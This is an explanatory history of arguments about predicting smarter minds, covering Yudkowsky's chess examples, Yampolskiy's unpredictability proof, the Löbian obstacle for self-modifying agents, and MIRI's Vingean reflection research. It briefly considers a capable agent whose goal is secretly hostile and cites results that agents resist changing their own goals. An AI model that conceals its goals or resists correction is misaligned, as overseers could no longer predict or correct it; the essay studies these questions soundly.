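Yudkowsky's 1996 definition of smartness depends on people being able to recognize a good move once someone points it out. In chess, this ability can't be perfect, so a weaker player can't rely on it to close the gap with a stronger one. A player with 37 legal moves can consider each in turn. If he could always tell the best one when he looked at it, he would find it within minutes and play as well as anybody. A weaker player must therefore fail to recognize some of the best moves even when he sees them, or take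 too long to do so. Deep Blue's team had this trouble when they mistook sound moves for bugs.

A solution can be easy to recognize but hard to find when there are too many options to go through. Anyone can see that a combination lock has opened, but finding the combination may take days. A person might therefore be able to check every plan a smarter mind proposed, and approve the good ones, without being able to predict any of them.

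These cases support only the modest conclusion that a player who is worse than another with the same time and tools can't use them to name every move the better player would make. The weaker player may still name nearly all of them, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a master beats a certain opponent in 90% of games, and a weaker player, using the best method available to him, wins only 50% against the same opponent. If the weaker player copies the moves he predicts the master would make, his game can differ from the master's only if at least one prediction is wrong. To explain the gap, at least 40% of his games must contain a wrong prediction. In games of 40 moves, an average of one error in a hundred moves would be enough.

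### A random player built from your own forecast

Yudkowsky next imagined an opponent whose moves were exactly as hard for him to predict as Kasparov's. Someone shows him a chess position, and he gives a probability for each move that Kasparov might make. A computer then picks a move at random, so that a move he gave 10% is chosen one time in ten. He called this player RYK, for "Randomized Yudkowsky-Kasparov". He would make the same forecast for RYK as for Kasparov on every turn, yet he could easily beat RYK, whereas he wrote that the real Kasparov "would crush me like a bug".

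To see why, suppose a game lasts 40 moves, every position has exactly one winning move, and the master always finds it. You give the winning move a 90% probability each turn. The random player chooses moves using your probabilities, so it has a 90% chance of finding the winning move on any one turn, but only about a 1.5% chance (0.9<sup>40</sup>) of finding all 40. You still expect the master to win, because your probabilities reflect your own uncertainty about which move is best, and the master doesn't share it.

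But this version makes you too strong. If you gave the winning move 90% every time, you could win by always playing the move you thought most likely. Suppose instead that in each position you give one move 90% and another 10%. The 90% move wins in nine positions out of ten, and the 10% move wins in the tenth. Your forecast is perfectly calibrated, but you can't tell which positions are the exceptions.

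| Player | Chance of the winning move on each turn | Chance of finding all 40 |
|---|---|---|
| The master | 100% | 100% |
| You, always playing your favorite | 90% | 1.5% |
| The random player | 82% | 0.04% |

The random player has an 82% chance of finding the winning move, which is the chance that it picks your favorite when your favorite wins (0.9 × 0.9) plus the chance that it picks the other move when that one wins (0.1 × 0.1). Over a whole game, you are about forty times more likely than it is to play without a mistake. This fits Yudkowsky's remark that RYK would be a far worse player than he was. Yudkowsky would always make the best move he could see, while RYK would make it only some of the time.

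Either opponent will play the move you gave 10% one time in ten, so it is equally surprising from both. If the master plays it, it must be the winning move, and you missed something good. If the random player plays it, there is still a 90% chance that your favorite was the winning move and your opponent has just made a mistake. Yudkowsky writes that he would groan at Kasparov's surprising move but "chuckle and rub" his hands at RYK's.

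The difference arises because the master's choice, unlike the random player's, depends on which move wins. Multiplying the 40 forecasts in the simpler version would give the master, too, only a 1.5% chance of winning. That would treat every departure from the forecast as an accident, when the master departs from it only for a better move.

A reasoner with unlimited computing power would make different forecasts for the two players, because it would know which move won and would give the master a 100% chance of making it. Yudkowsky says he can make the same forecast for both because he is "not logically omniscient". He knows the rules of chess but can't work out everything that follows from them, and he doesn't hold in his mind a probability for every possible complete game. He uses his own knowledge of chess to forecast the moves and what he knows about Kasparov to forecast the result.

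Yudkowsky wrote that RYK would sometimes make dreadful moves that Kasparov "would never make", such as opening with the pawn in front of the king's knight. Some readers objected that RYK makes a move only if Yudkowsky gave it some probability, in which case he did not believe that Kasparov would never make it. This is a fair criticism of the example, because Yudkowsky should have given a probability of almost zero to an opening he could identify as hopeless. The comparison still holds, because in the game with two candidate moves, there are many positions where the master would never play your second choice, and you give it 10% because you don't know which positions they are.

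Yudkowsky adds that the more a superior player's move surprises him, the more confident he becomes that he will lose. This holds only if he remains sure that the player is superior. A strange move is also some evidence that the player is tired, has misread the board, or isn't trying to win. When Deep Blue's team saw a strange move, they suspected a bug, and sometimes they were right. One odd move from Kasparov would hardly count against his long record of winning, but the same move from a player Yudkowsky knew nothing about would give him much less reason to expect to lose.

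Unpredictable moves can also lead to a predictable result when the player making them isn't clever. One reader pointed out that you can't predict the moves of an opponent that picks legal moves at random, but you can be fairly confident of beating it. The more stupid and unexpected its moves are, the more confident you become.

### Predicting the result from the goal

On 25 October 2008, Yudkowsky followed this with a post called "Belief in Intelligence". He asked what it means to believe that Kasparov is better than an ordinary grandmaster if you play too badly to tell their moves apart. He would forecast the same moves for either player in any position. But the belief still predicts that the game will end in one of the vast number of positions that count as a win for Kasparov, which may have little else in common. A draw or a loss would prove that prediction wrong.

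His everyday example is a friend who drives you to the airport in a city you don't know. You can predict that the car will reach the airport without knowing where the journey starts or which way the car will turn at the next junction. But you need to know that your friend wants you to catch your flight, can plan a route, and knows the city. Yudkowsky found this remarkable because people usually predict a physical system by working forward from its present state, as when they calculate the paths of the planets step by step.

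A reader who knew about control systems found nothing remarkable in Yudkowsky's reasoning. You can predict that a thermostat will keep a room at 20°C without knowing when it will turn the heating on, since that depends on the weather and on how many people come in. The reader explained that the thermostat switches the heating on or off according to what will bring the room to the set temperature. This supports Yudkowsky's reasoning but makes it less special, because the method works for anything that reliably adjusts to reach a target, including a thermostat, which is not smarter than the person predicting it.

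Another reader suggested a pinball machine, where the ball's bounces are hard to predict but it always ends up in the hole. The discussion that followed brought out how this differs from the chess game. If you know the chances of the ball going left or right at every point, you can calculate where it will finish. You can't predict how the game will finish from the probabilities you assign to Kasparov's moves alone, because you assign the same probabilities to RYK's. You also need to know that Kasparov is choosing his moves to win.

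Vinge needed a distinction like this in his 1993 essay, which called superhuman minds unknowable and then described them. But forecasting where such a mind's actions will lead requires separate evidence about its goal. In 1998 Bostrom proposed predicting a superintelligence from its values. Yudkowsky could not have used that method then, because he doubted that a superintelligence would keep any values its makers gave it.

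An error about the goal also does more harm when the agent is capable. If your friend secretly wants you to miss your flight, his knowledge of the city makes you more likely to miss it. Overrating a chess player makes you too confident about one game, but if you judge an agent's ability correctly and mistake its goal, you will confidently predict the wrong result, and each new sign of its ability will make you more confident.

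### Yampolskiy's proof

In 2019 Yampolskiy presented a version of the prediction argument as a proof about artificial intelligence. He defined unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict what specific actions" a system will take, even if we know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person could accurately predict its decisions.

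This argument extends Yudkowsky's from chess moves to decisions of every kind, and Yampolskiy refers readers to Yudkowsky's posts for an easy introduction. The argument is weaker in this wider form. A chess player who makes a master's moves in every position gets the master's results, and those results are what people mean by playing well. But there is no agreed way to measure smartness in general. The proof needs a definition of smartness to show that someone who makes the same decisions as the system is as smart as the system, and it does not provide one. It also sets no limits on time or tools, so it is unclear whether a person who worked through the system's program over many centuries would count as equally smart.

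Yampolskiy later co-wrote a survey, *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), that raises some of these doubts. Its table marks the proof as not rigorous, with the query "definition of superhuman?" Brcic and Yampolskiy say the proof depends on a definition it never states and does not rule out occasional predictions that are imperfect but precise enough. Yampolskiy had already conceded in the 2019 paper that people might predict such a system better than chance.

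Yampolskiy also suggests a rule of thumb that the amount of surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between a system and the person predicting it. RYK is a counterexample because its moves surprise Yudkowsky exactly as often as Kasparov's do, although it plays worse than Yudkowsky.

The paper is more useful where it goes beyond the proof and collects examples of what people can predict. In one, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld studied processes that nobody can predict in detail except by running them step by step. They found that some of these processes become predictable if the observer ignores small details and looks only at the large-scale pattern. The results are predictable without any intelligence or goal, and the example comes from mathematics instead of an analogy with chess players.

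Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". His proof does not show this, because a person might guarantee that a system stays within some limit without predicting its actions. Deep Blue's programmers, for example, could make sure that it never played an illegal move without knowing which legal move it would play. Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which says that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a particular way. But that theorem applies to stupid programs as much as to clever ones, and it does not prevent engineers from checking a program they have written to be easy to check.

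Brcic and Yampolskiy ask how much predictability, short of perfection, would be enough. The proof can't help answer this, because it doesn't distinguish between someone who mispredicts every second decision and someone who mispredicts one in a million.

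## 2013: the Vingean principle in the theory of self-modifying agents

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff turned the limit on prediction into a requirement for machines that build other machines. Their paper, "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle", calls it the Vingean principle: an agent should be able to approve a more capable successor without working out exactly what it will do. A weaker player can't predict all of a better player's moves, so under the principle a sound design must not depend on predicting them.

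The paper credits the idea to "Vinge (1984)". That year doesn't match the *Omni* column of January 1983, the story note of 1987 or the NASA essay of 1993, and none of the three contains a rule about how one agent should reason about another. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted to separate this "isolated thesis" from the word "Singularity", which people had by then used for fast technological change, as the character in Stiegler's story did, and for many other things.

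Yudkowsky announced an early draft in June 2013, in a post called *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. He and Herreshoff had worked on it at two MIRI workshops, the first with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano. A design tiles if an agent of that design approves building successors of the same design, and those successors approve building the next ones in turn. In *Tiling agents theory*, Yudkowsky compares such agents to repeating tiles on a plane.

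Researchers studied such chains because of I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a better one. In the 2013 MIRI interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, Fallenstein explained that the last machine in the chain must still have the good goals given to the first, even after many rounds of self-improvement. Fallenstein worked on mathematical models of human and animal behavior at Bristol University and had attended two MIRI workshops.

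### A parent, a successor and two registers

The paper describes very simple agents, each with a goal G and a fixed list of axioms from which it can prove things. An agent takes an action only if it has proved that the action achieves G. The parent is called A1 and its successor A0, so the numbers count down towards the last agent in the chain.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent can set two registers, which are places in a computer's memory that each hold a number. It earns $20 if the two numbers add up to 8 and multiply to 12. Leaving the registers alone earns $0, and any other setting costs $1,000. An agent that guessed would probably lose $1,000, but an agent that waits for a proof is safe, because it sets the registers to 2 and 6 only after proving that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12.

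The agents may also leave the registers alone, because this does no harm even though it doesn't achieve the goal. The outcome must therefore be either no change or the goal, written in the paper as ∅ ∨ G, where ∅ means that nothing important happens and ∨ means "or".

Suppose that A1 builds A0 to set the registers. A1 can read A0's program and see that A0 never touches them without a proof. So A1 can establish that if it builds A0, then for every action A0 takes, A0 will have *proved* that the action leads to the goal or to no change. Before approving A0, however, A1 needs to know that the action really will lead there. In slightly simplified notation, A1 needs this:

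> A1 ⊢ built(A0) → ∀b [takes(A0, b) → (∅ ∨ G)]

The sign ⊢ means "can prove", the arrow means "if … then", and ∀b means "for every action b". In words, A1 can prove that if it builds A0, then for every action b, if A0 takes b, the result will be either no change or the goal.

### "Every action" and no particular action

The formula doesn't mention 2 or 6. A1 could solve this puzzle easily, but the same formula would work if the puzzle were far too hard for A1 and only A0 could solve it. In the mathematics, the Vingean principle becomes the rule that the parent may mention the successor's actions only inside a quantifier, which is an expression such as "for every". The parent may therefore reason about all the actions the successor might take but not about any particular one, much as Deep Blue's programmers could rule out illegal moves in general.

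The rule and its name date from MIRI's April 2013 workshop, according to a comment, evidently Yudkowsky's, on Fallenstein's August 2012 post *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*. The commenter extends the rule to whatever the successor will perceive, because a parent that had to consider every case separately would face too many. The number of cases is the number of possible perceptions, times the number of possible actions, times the number of possible states of the world. A successor with thirty on-off sensors can receive about a billion combinations of readings, and each additional sensor doubles the total. A parent that could check a billion cases would therefore have to build something very small, and the commenter concludes that the successor would have to be "logarithmically smaller".

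This justification differs from the prediction argument because it applies even if the successor is stupid. A thermostat that read a thousand on-off sensors would have far too many possible inputs for anyone to check, although a person could say what it would do given any one set of readings. So there are two separate reasons for the rule. The parent may be unable to work out what a smarter successor would do in a given case, and there may be too many cases to consider even when each is easy.

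The rule also creates the paper's main difficulty. If A1 knew that A0 would set the registers to 2 and 6, it could do the arithmetic itself, see that the action earns $20, and have no need to rely on A0's proof. But if A1 doesn't know which action A0 will take, it can rely only on the fact that A0 will have proved that the action works. A1 then has to infer from this that the action does work.

### Löb's theorem

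A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents the machine from trusting proofs in the formal system it uses, though that step seems harmless. As Fallenstein pointed out, people trust proofs in that system, or they would have given the machine a different one, so the machine ought to be able to trust them as well.

A formal system is a list of axioms with rules for deriving further statements from them. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, which has axioms for the whole numbers. A proof is a series of lines that a machine can check without understanding them. Logicians can assign a code number to every statement and proof, so a system that deals only with numbers can express claims about what it can prove. For any statement φ, it can express "φ is provable", which logicians write as □φ.

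Löb's theorem applies to any system at least as strong as Peano arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true", it can also prove φ. So the system can establish its own reliability about φ only when it can prove φ anyway.

The proof uses a statement L that refers to itself: "if L is provable, then φ". Logicians can construct such a statement from the code numbers. Suppose the system can prove "if φ is provable, then φ". It can then carry out the following steps.

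1. Suppose that L is provable. Since L is the statement "if L is provable, then φ", there is a proof of that statement.
2. There is also a proof that L is provable, because a machine can check the proof of L line by line.
3. Combining these two proofs gives a proof of φ. So if L is provable, φ is provable.
4. By assumption, if φ is provable, then φ. So if L is provable, then φ.
5. The last sentence is L itself, so the system has now proved L.
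6. L is therefore provable, and by step 4, φ follows.

None of these steps uses any information about φ, so the reasoning also works if φ is false, and an agent that trusted all of its own proofs could prove anything. For example, the claim that setting the registers to 3 and 5 earns $20 is false, because 3 and 5 add up to 8 but multiply to 15. If A1 could prove "if this claim is provable, then it is true", A1 could also prove the claim, and would then be free to choose those settings and lose $1,000.

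Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a better-known special case. If φ is an obvious falsehood, such as 0 = 1, then "if φ is provable, then φ" means that the system never proves φ. A consistent system, one that never proves a contradiction, can't prove this about itself.

A1 doesn't know which claims A0 will prove, so it can't avoid the theorem by trusting A0 only about true claims. Because the formula covers every action, A1 would have to trust any proof A0 might find. The Löbian obstacle is that, if the two agents use the same axioms, this amounts to A1 trusting its own proofs, which Löb's theorem rules out.

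The theorem gives no reason to suspect that the proofs are wrong. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, the mathematician Nik Weaver (2013) shows how strange this is by imagining a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it, using the same axioms. The assistant reports that it has proved a statement on which the machine is waiting to act. The machine knows that the assistant reasons exactly as it does, but it can't act on the report until it has checked the proof line by line, even though it already knows how the check will turn out.

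Fetching the proof works for a single statement, but it doesn't help a parent that has to decide now about everything its successor will do later, because the successor hasn't found those proofs yet. A1 could insist on seeing each proof before A0 acts, but then A1 would be approving actions one at a time and could never hand over the work.

### How trust runs out

One way around the theorem is to give the parent stronger axioms than its successor, since the theorem doesn't prevent a system from proving that a weaker one is reliable. Level 1 consists of Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "if Peano arithmetic proves φ, then φ" for each statement φ. Level 2 adds the same kind of axioms about level 1, and so on upwards.

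Fallenstein's 2012 post uses a game run by Professor Quirrell, a villain from the Harry Potter books, to show what goes wrong. The player starts with one point. On each turn, Quirrell presents a computer program, and the player can take the points and stop, self-destruct and lose everything, or accept the program, which doubles the points and lets the program make the next choice. Quirrell wants the game to end in self-destruction, so a player should accept only a program that never self-destructs and that accepts only programs meeting the same condition.

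This reproduces the main feature of self-modification, since accepting a program means handing over control to it. A program that reasons at level 7 won't accept an exact copy of itself, but it will accept a program at level 6, because it accepts as true anything proved at that level. That program will accept one at level 5, and so on down to level 0, where the program accepts no others. Even if Quirrell presents only safe programs, in the most helpful order, the doubling stops after a fixed number of rounds.

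Starting at level one million only delays the point at which the levels run out. Starting at an infinite level doesn't help either. A program that trusted every finite level would have to hand over to a successor at some particular finite level, and from there the levels would run out as before. Mathematicians can define higher infinite levels, but any descending sequence that starts from one of them still ends after finitely many steps.

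Each step down also removes some ability, as a puzzle called the hydra game illustrates. A player cuts heads off a branching monster, which grows new ones after each cut. The player always wins eventually, whatever the order of the cuts. Peano arithmetic can prove this for hydras of any given height, but it can't prove it for every hydra, while level 1 can. A parent that built a successor one level down would therefore be making a machine that couldn't solve some problems the parent could, even though the aim is to build a smarter one.

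### Programs that recognize themselves

A program can win Quirrell's game more simply if it has a special rule for accepting copies of itself. Several readers of Fallenstein's post explored this approach. Wei Dai, for instance, found a program that also accepts faster or more compact versions of itself, as long as it can prove that they behave the same way it does.

In the discussion, Yudkowsky raised two objections. One was that such a program treats rewriting itself differently from everything else it does. If it assembled a copy of itself out of transistors on the other side of the room, the special rule wouldn't apply to the copy. The program would draw an arbitrary line between itself and the world and apply different standards of proof on either side.

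His second objection appealed to the prediction argument. Many systems let a parent trust a successor if the parent knows exactly what the successor will do, but a parent can't calculate every action of a successor smarter than itself. Another participant replied with a counterexample, a modified game in which each new program arrives encrypted and the encryption gets harder to break every round. Later programs also get more time. The first program doesn't have enough time to work out what its distant successors will do, but it can still trust them because it can prove that they all follow the same rule it does.

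The counterexample refutes the second objection as Yudkowsky stated it, because it shows that a parent can sometimes trust a successor without running into Löb's theorem, even when it can't calculate the successor's moves. But each successor in the modified game differs from its parent only in being faster. Löb's theorem is an obstacle again when the parent wants to approve a successor that may find new methods, and knows only that the successor will have proved that those methods work.

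### An endless series of theories

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered two ways to keep a chain of agents going indefinitely. The first uses an endless series of theories, T0, T1, T2 and so on, each containing all of Peano arithmetic. An agent using one theory can trust the next theory in the series but not its own. An agent using T0 can therefore build one that uses T1, which can build one that uses T2, and so on.

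This fails in its plain form. The theories differ only in their indices, so T0 can prove that raising every index in a T0 proof by one gives a T1 proof. Since T0 trusts T1, it ends up trusting itself, and by Löb's theorem it can then prove anything.

The repair is to let theory number *n* trust the next one only if *n* is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in ZF. ZF is a standard system of axioms for set theory, in which mathematicians can carry out nearly all of their work. If ZF is consistent, as most mathematicians believe, no number is the code of such a proof, and the condition always holds. Peano arithmetic can check the condition for any particular number by a routine calculation, so every agent in the chain can trust its successor. But Peano arithmetic can't prove that the condition holds for *all* numbers, because that would amount to proving ZF consistent. So T0 can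 no longer prove that raising the numbers always works, and can't use that result to trust itself.

The argument that T0 is now consistent also relies on this gap. If T0 contained a contradiction, the error would have to come from its trust in T1, the error in T1 from its trust in T2, and so on without end. That could happen only if the condition held for every number, which would make ZF consistent. This reasoning can be carried out in a system only slightly stronger than Peano arithmetic, so a contradiction in T0 would yield a proof in that system that ZF is consistent. The system is too weak to prove that, so T0 contains no contradiction.

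The drawback is that every agent in the chain holds a false belief. T0 can prove that if the condition held for all numbers, T0 would be inconsistent. It therefore concludes that the condition fails somewhere, which means that set theory contains a contradiction. This belief could affect what an agent does. An agent whose goal was to find a contradiction in ZF could prove that a machine searching every possible proof would eventually find one. It would therefore approve building the machine, which would then run forever.

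### Fallenstein's unknown number

The second workaround comes from Fallenstein, whose first proof of it contained a mistake. *How to cheat Löb's theorem my second try* gives the corrected proof. This workaround uses a single theory for every agent. The theory extends Peano arithmetic with a constant, κ (kappa), which stands for a whole number that the axioms don't specify.

The new axioms allow a limited kind of trust. If κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves a statement, the statement is true once κ − 1 replaces κ throughout. An agent asks whether a successor is safe for κ steps, rather than forever. A successor is safe for κ steps if no chain of κ or fewer handovers starting from it can end in disaster.

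Suppose a parent considers a successor of the same design, which will accept another program only after proving that it is safe for κ steps. Löb's theorem prevents the parent from concluding that this program is safe for κ steps. But if κ is greater than 0, the new axioms let the parent conclude that the program is safe for κ − 1 steps. The handover from the successor to the program adds one step, for a total of κ. If κ is 0, there are no steps to check. In both cases the successor is safe for κ steps, so the parent approves it. The successor can approve the next agent by the same reasoning, without any loss of trust.

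Reasoning from outside the theory shows that it is reliable whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms don't apply, and what remains is ordinary Peano arithmetic. If everything the theory proves is true when κ is 5, then the new axioms are true when κ is 6, because they only require that proved statements hold with 5 in place of 6. The same step works from each whole number to the next. So if the theory proves that a program is safe for κ steps, the program is safe for any number of steps.

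Herreshoff asked why this didn't conflict with Löb's theorem. The statement 0 = 1 doesn't contain κ, so replacing κ with κ − 1 leaves it unchanged, and the theory seems to contain the forbidden axiom "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1". Fallenstein answered that the axiom also requires κ to be greater than 0. The theory can't prove that, so it can't use the axiom to prove its own consistency.

This workaround doesn't require the agents to believe that set theory is contradictory, but it is odd in another way. It isn't clear what κ would mean to an agent, or what it would be like for a rational agent to believe the axioms about it. People outside the system know that κ could be any number, so the chain is safe for as long as anyone likes, but an agent inside it can only prove that the chain is safe for κ steps and can't prove that κ is greater than 0.

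### What the workarounds achieve

In both constructions, the chain of successors has no fixed end, and no agent in it falls below a fixed level of mathematical strength. This meets two of the requirements Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had in mind. Two others are harder to meet.

| Requirement | Do the workarounds meet it? |
|---|---|
| The chain of successors can continue indefinitely | Yes |
| Every successor keeps at least the strength of a fixed set of axioms | Yes |
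| An agent can rely on the proofs of any agent with the same axioms | Only in a restricted form |
| An agent that knows it can prove each case of a general claim can also prove the claim | No |

In the series of theories, an agent trusts the next theory but never one with the same number as its own. In Fallenstein's version, the agent's trust depends on κ being greater than 0. So neither agent could simply accept what an equal it happened to meet told it.

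The last requirement is called reflective coherence, and the hydra game shows what goes wrong without it. Peano arithmetic can prove that, for every height, it has a proof that the player wins, but it can't prove that the player always wins. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether anyone could design a system without this gap.

Weaver proved that no system can be coherent if it is consistent, includes Peano arithmetic, and has axioms that a computer can list. The proof starts from the claim, about any given number, that the number is not the code of a proof that 0 = 1. If the claim is true, a routine calculation proves it. If it is false, the system is inconsistent and can prove anything, including the claim. The system can formalize this reasoning, so it can prove that, for each number, the claim is provable. A coherent system could then prove that no number is the code of such a proof. It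 would thus prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. So one of the requirements that the workarounds fail to meet is impossible to meet as stated.

Weaver suggested changing when a machine is allowed to act. In the simplest version, a machine that may act when it has proved a statement may also act when it has proved that the statement is provable. This solves the problem of the theorem-proving assistant. To handle reflective coherence too, he introduced assertibility, a weaker notion than truth. A statement is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it. Each machine can then prove that everything its own system proves is assertible, and it may act on assertible statements as if it had proved them. It never has to conclude that they are true, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

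Delegating real decisions is harder, because the parent must vouch for every judgment the successor might make. Weaver pointed out that the parent can avoid this by forbidding the successor to act, so that it only proves theorems and the parent decides what to do with them. For a machine rewriting its own program, this might mean leaving some parts of the program off limits. He called the two workarounds clever but said they had a "nonstandard flavor", which he thought was probably unavoidable unless someone changed the problem itself. His own solution for successors that act also relies on unspecified quantities, in this case an endless list of unknown numbers, each greater than the next. Ordinary whole numbers cannot form such a list.

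### Whether the obstacle matters for AI

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not expect this difficulty to stop anyone from building AI. Yudkowsky described the content of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* as "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". He defended it by comparing it to chess. A method for playing perfect chess with unlimited computing power is very far from Deep Blue, but someone who can't describe that method doesn't understand the problem well enough to build a real chess program. Similarly, he thought, people who couldn't explain how a simple proving agent might trust its successor were not close to building a stable self-modifying AI. He admitted he couldn't be certain the comparison held.

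Yudkowsky chose proofs because errors accumulate. If a machine has an independent 0.1% chance of damaging its own goals each time it rewrites itself, the chance that they are still intact after a thousand rewrites is only about 37%. Testing each new version on sample problems always leaves some risk of this kind. But a proof is as reliable as its axioms, so if they are true, a thousand proofs are as safe as one. He thought proofs might suit the early stages of self-modification, because a computer chip is much more predictable than the rest of the world.

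Fallenstein gave MIRI a similar argument with larger numbers. A risk below one in 100 billion at each rewrite would be enough to keep a 99% chance of success over a billion rewrites. No experiment could establish such a figure, because nobody can test beforehand what the machine will do once it is superintelligent. The Vingean principle therefore applies to human engineers too. They can only make a general argument about all the machine's actions, and proof is the most reliable form of general argument that people have.

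Luke Muehlhauser, interviewing Fallenstein, doubted that proofs could do this much. As he understood it, methods for proving that software is correct don't scale well, because they need a great deal of computing, and writing down what the program is supposed to do alone takes many hours of skilled work. Fallenstein replied that future machines would be better at this than people are, and wouldn't get bored. That may well be true of the proofs, but a proof that A0 will achieve G is of little use if G is a poor description of what people want, and the paper assumes that the programmers have got G right.

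One reader of Yudkowsky's announcement questioned the choice of model. The reader suggested that a self-improving system might equally resemble the Chinese economy, or a chess program that studies its past games and adjusts how it scores positions, much like the checkers program that Wiener described in 1960. Neither proves anything before it changes. The reader thought that there might be ten billion models as likely as this one, so work on any single model would almost certainly be irrelevant. Somebody answered that the purpose was to have a definite starting point, because once researchers have a formal model, they can state exactly what it fails to do.

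The figure of ten billion was arbitrary, but the complaint has some force. The obstacle depends on agents acting only on proofs, and Fallenstein agreed that any practical AI would have to reason with probabilities. She still didn't expect the problem to go away, because Löb's theorem is one of a family of results about self-reference, and simple ways of reasoning about probabilities run into similar trouble. By contrast, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from the observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically.

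Other researchers still treat it as an unresolved problem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that it also affects standard logics of knowledge and belief. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) lists it among the formal limits on certifying a successor, but requires only approximate trust over a limited period.

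## 2014 to 2016: Vingean reflection as a research problem

The 2013 workarounds were for agents that act only on proofs, and hardly anyone expected to build one. Over the next three years, MIRI's researchers tried to state the underlying problem in a form that did not depend on such agents. In January 2015 Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares published a report on it, "Vingean Reflection: Reliable Reasoning for Self-Improving Agents". In its abstract, they define Vingean reflection as an agent's reasoning about its own future versions, which may be far more intelligent. They use the prediction argument to show that the agent has to reason about these versions in general terms.

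Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, don't credit Vinge with that argument. They credit him only with stressing, in his 1993 essay, how hard it is for people to predict smarter minds.

*Agent Foundations*, MIRI's research agenda, explains why the topic seemed urgent. Soares and Fallenstein thought people were unlikely to design a superintelligent machine directly. People were more likely to build a generally intelligent machine, which would then improve itself or build something better. The outcome would depend on how well that first machine reasoned about what it was making. Engineers can already check that the software in a military drone obeys its rules of engagement. Checking an AI general running a whole war is a different kind of task, because a good general comes up with strategies nobody expected.

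The agenda also favored problems that people could not safely hand over to an AI system. Vingean reflection fits that condition well, because anyone who asked a machine how to tell whether a smarter machine was trustworthy would already have to trust the first machine's answer.

### Why expected utility breaks the principle

In the usual model, a rational agent maximizes expected utility. It scores each option by multiplying the value of every possible result by its probability and adding these up, then chooses the option with the highest total. Fallenstein and Soares say that this model violates the Vingean principle. The agenda explains why in terms of backwards induction, a method that works through a tree of decisions from the ends to the beginning.

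Suppose a parent can either keep $10 or build a successor. If it builds the successor, a coin toss selects one of two numbers, and the successor must say whether that number is prime. A right answer earns $100 and a wrong one loses $100.

- Keep the $10
- Build the successor
  - Heads: the number is 8,051
    - Answer "prime": lose $100
    - Answer "not prime": gain $100
  - Tails: the number is 8,053
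    - Answer "prime": gain $100
    - Answer "not prime": lose $100

The parent starts with the successor's choices. After heads, the successor will answer "not prime", because 8,051 is 83 × 97, and after tails, it will answer "prime". Each answer earns $100, so the parent values the successor at $100 and builds it.

This is the right decision, but the parent had to know which number was prime before it could write the amounts at the ends of the tree, so it could have answered the questions itself. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that such a successor would not be smarter than its parent in any way.

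The trouble comes from probability theory, which assumes that a reasoner knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs, an assumption called logical omniscience. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues illustrate it in *Logical Induction* (2016) with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. By the rules of probability, a consequence is at least as probable as the statement it follows from. So a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated any digits of π. The parent in the example must be equally sure about 8,053.

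The standard model works well for a successor that only has more information. For example, if the successor will see how a coin landed and the parent won't, the parent can plan for both outcomes. But the model cannot represent a successor that starts from the same facts and thinks better. *Embedded Agency* (2019) identifies the same limitation.

A human employer would instead reason that one of the two answers must be right and that the applicant is good at arithmetic, so hiring them is worth about $100. The employer doesn't need to find out whether 8,051 is prime. Fallenstein and Soares wanted a formal model of this kind of reasoning, which reaches the correct total without working out the values at the ends of the tree.

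The gap affects some reassuring results about self-modifying agents. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved in 2016 that under certain conditions an agent will not want to change its own goals, because a future self with other goals would do worse by the agent's present standards. One condition is that the agent can predict how a modification will affect its future policy, meaning what it will do in each situation. An agent can't make that prediction in detail for a successor smarter than itself.

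The proof-based agents of 2013 could approve a successor without knowing its moves, but they accepted any successor they could prove was good enough. They had no way to choose the better of two acceptable successors, which is what expected utility is for. *Embedded Agency* points out that the results on Vingean reflection covered only limited decision procedures of this sort. Demski and colleagues later returned to agents that do maximize expected utility.

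### Why they kept working with proofs

Fallenstein and Soares thought real agents were unlikely to base their behavior entirely on formal proofs. They used proofs because they knew of no better formal model of abstract reasoning. A proof can cover every action a successor might take without naming any of them, and no existing theory of probability could do the same for a reasoner that hadn't worked out all the consequences of what it knew.

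They also made a practical argument for formal logic. People already use it when they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software. A machine might do most of its thinking less formally and still require something like a proof before it rewrote itself.

Soares and Fallenstein expected readers to dismiss the Löbian obstacle as a quirk of formal logic. They replied, much as Fallenstein had in 2013, that early methods of probabilistic reasoning had run into similar trouble. The reply was fair, but it applied only to the systems people had tried so far.

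Soares and Fallenstein also defended theory more generally, adding some history to Yudkowsky's comparison with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on a supposed chess-playing machine. He argued that no machine could play chess on its own, because each step a machine takes determines the next, while the position on the board does not determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon answered this objection by describing ideal play as a search through a tree of moves and replies. Soares and Fallenstein hoped to do for intelligence in general what Shannon had done for chess. They admitted that practice had come before theory in many fields, but thought that some of the theory had to come first where mistakes could kill people.

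### The vocabulary on Arbital

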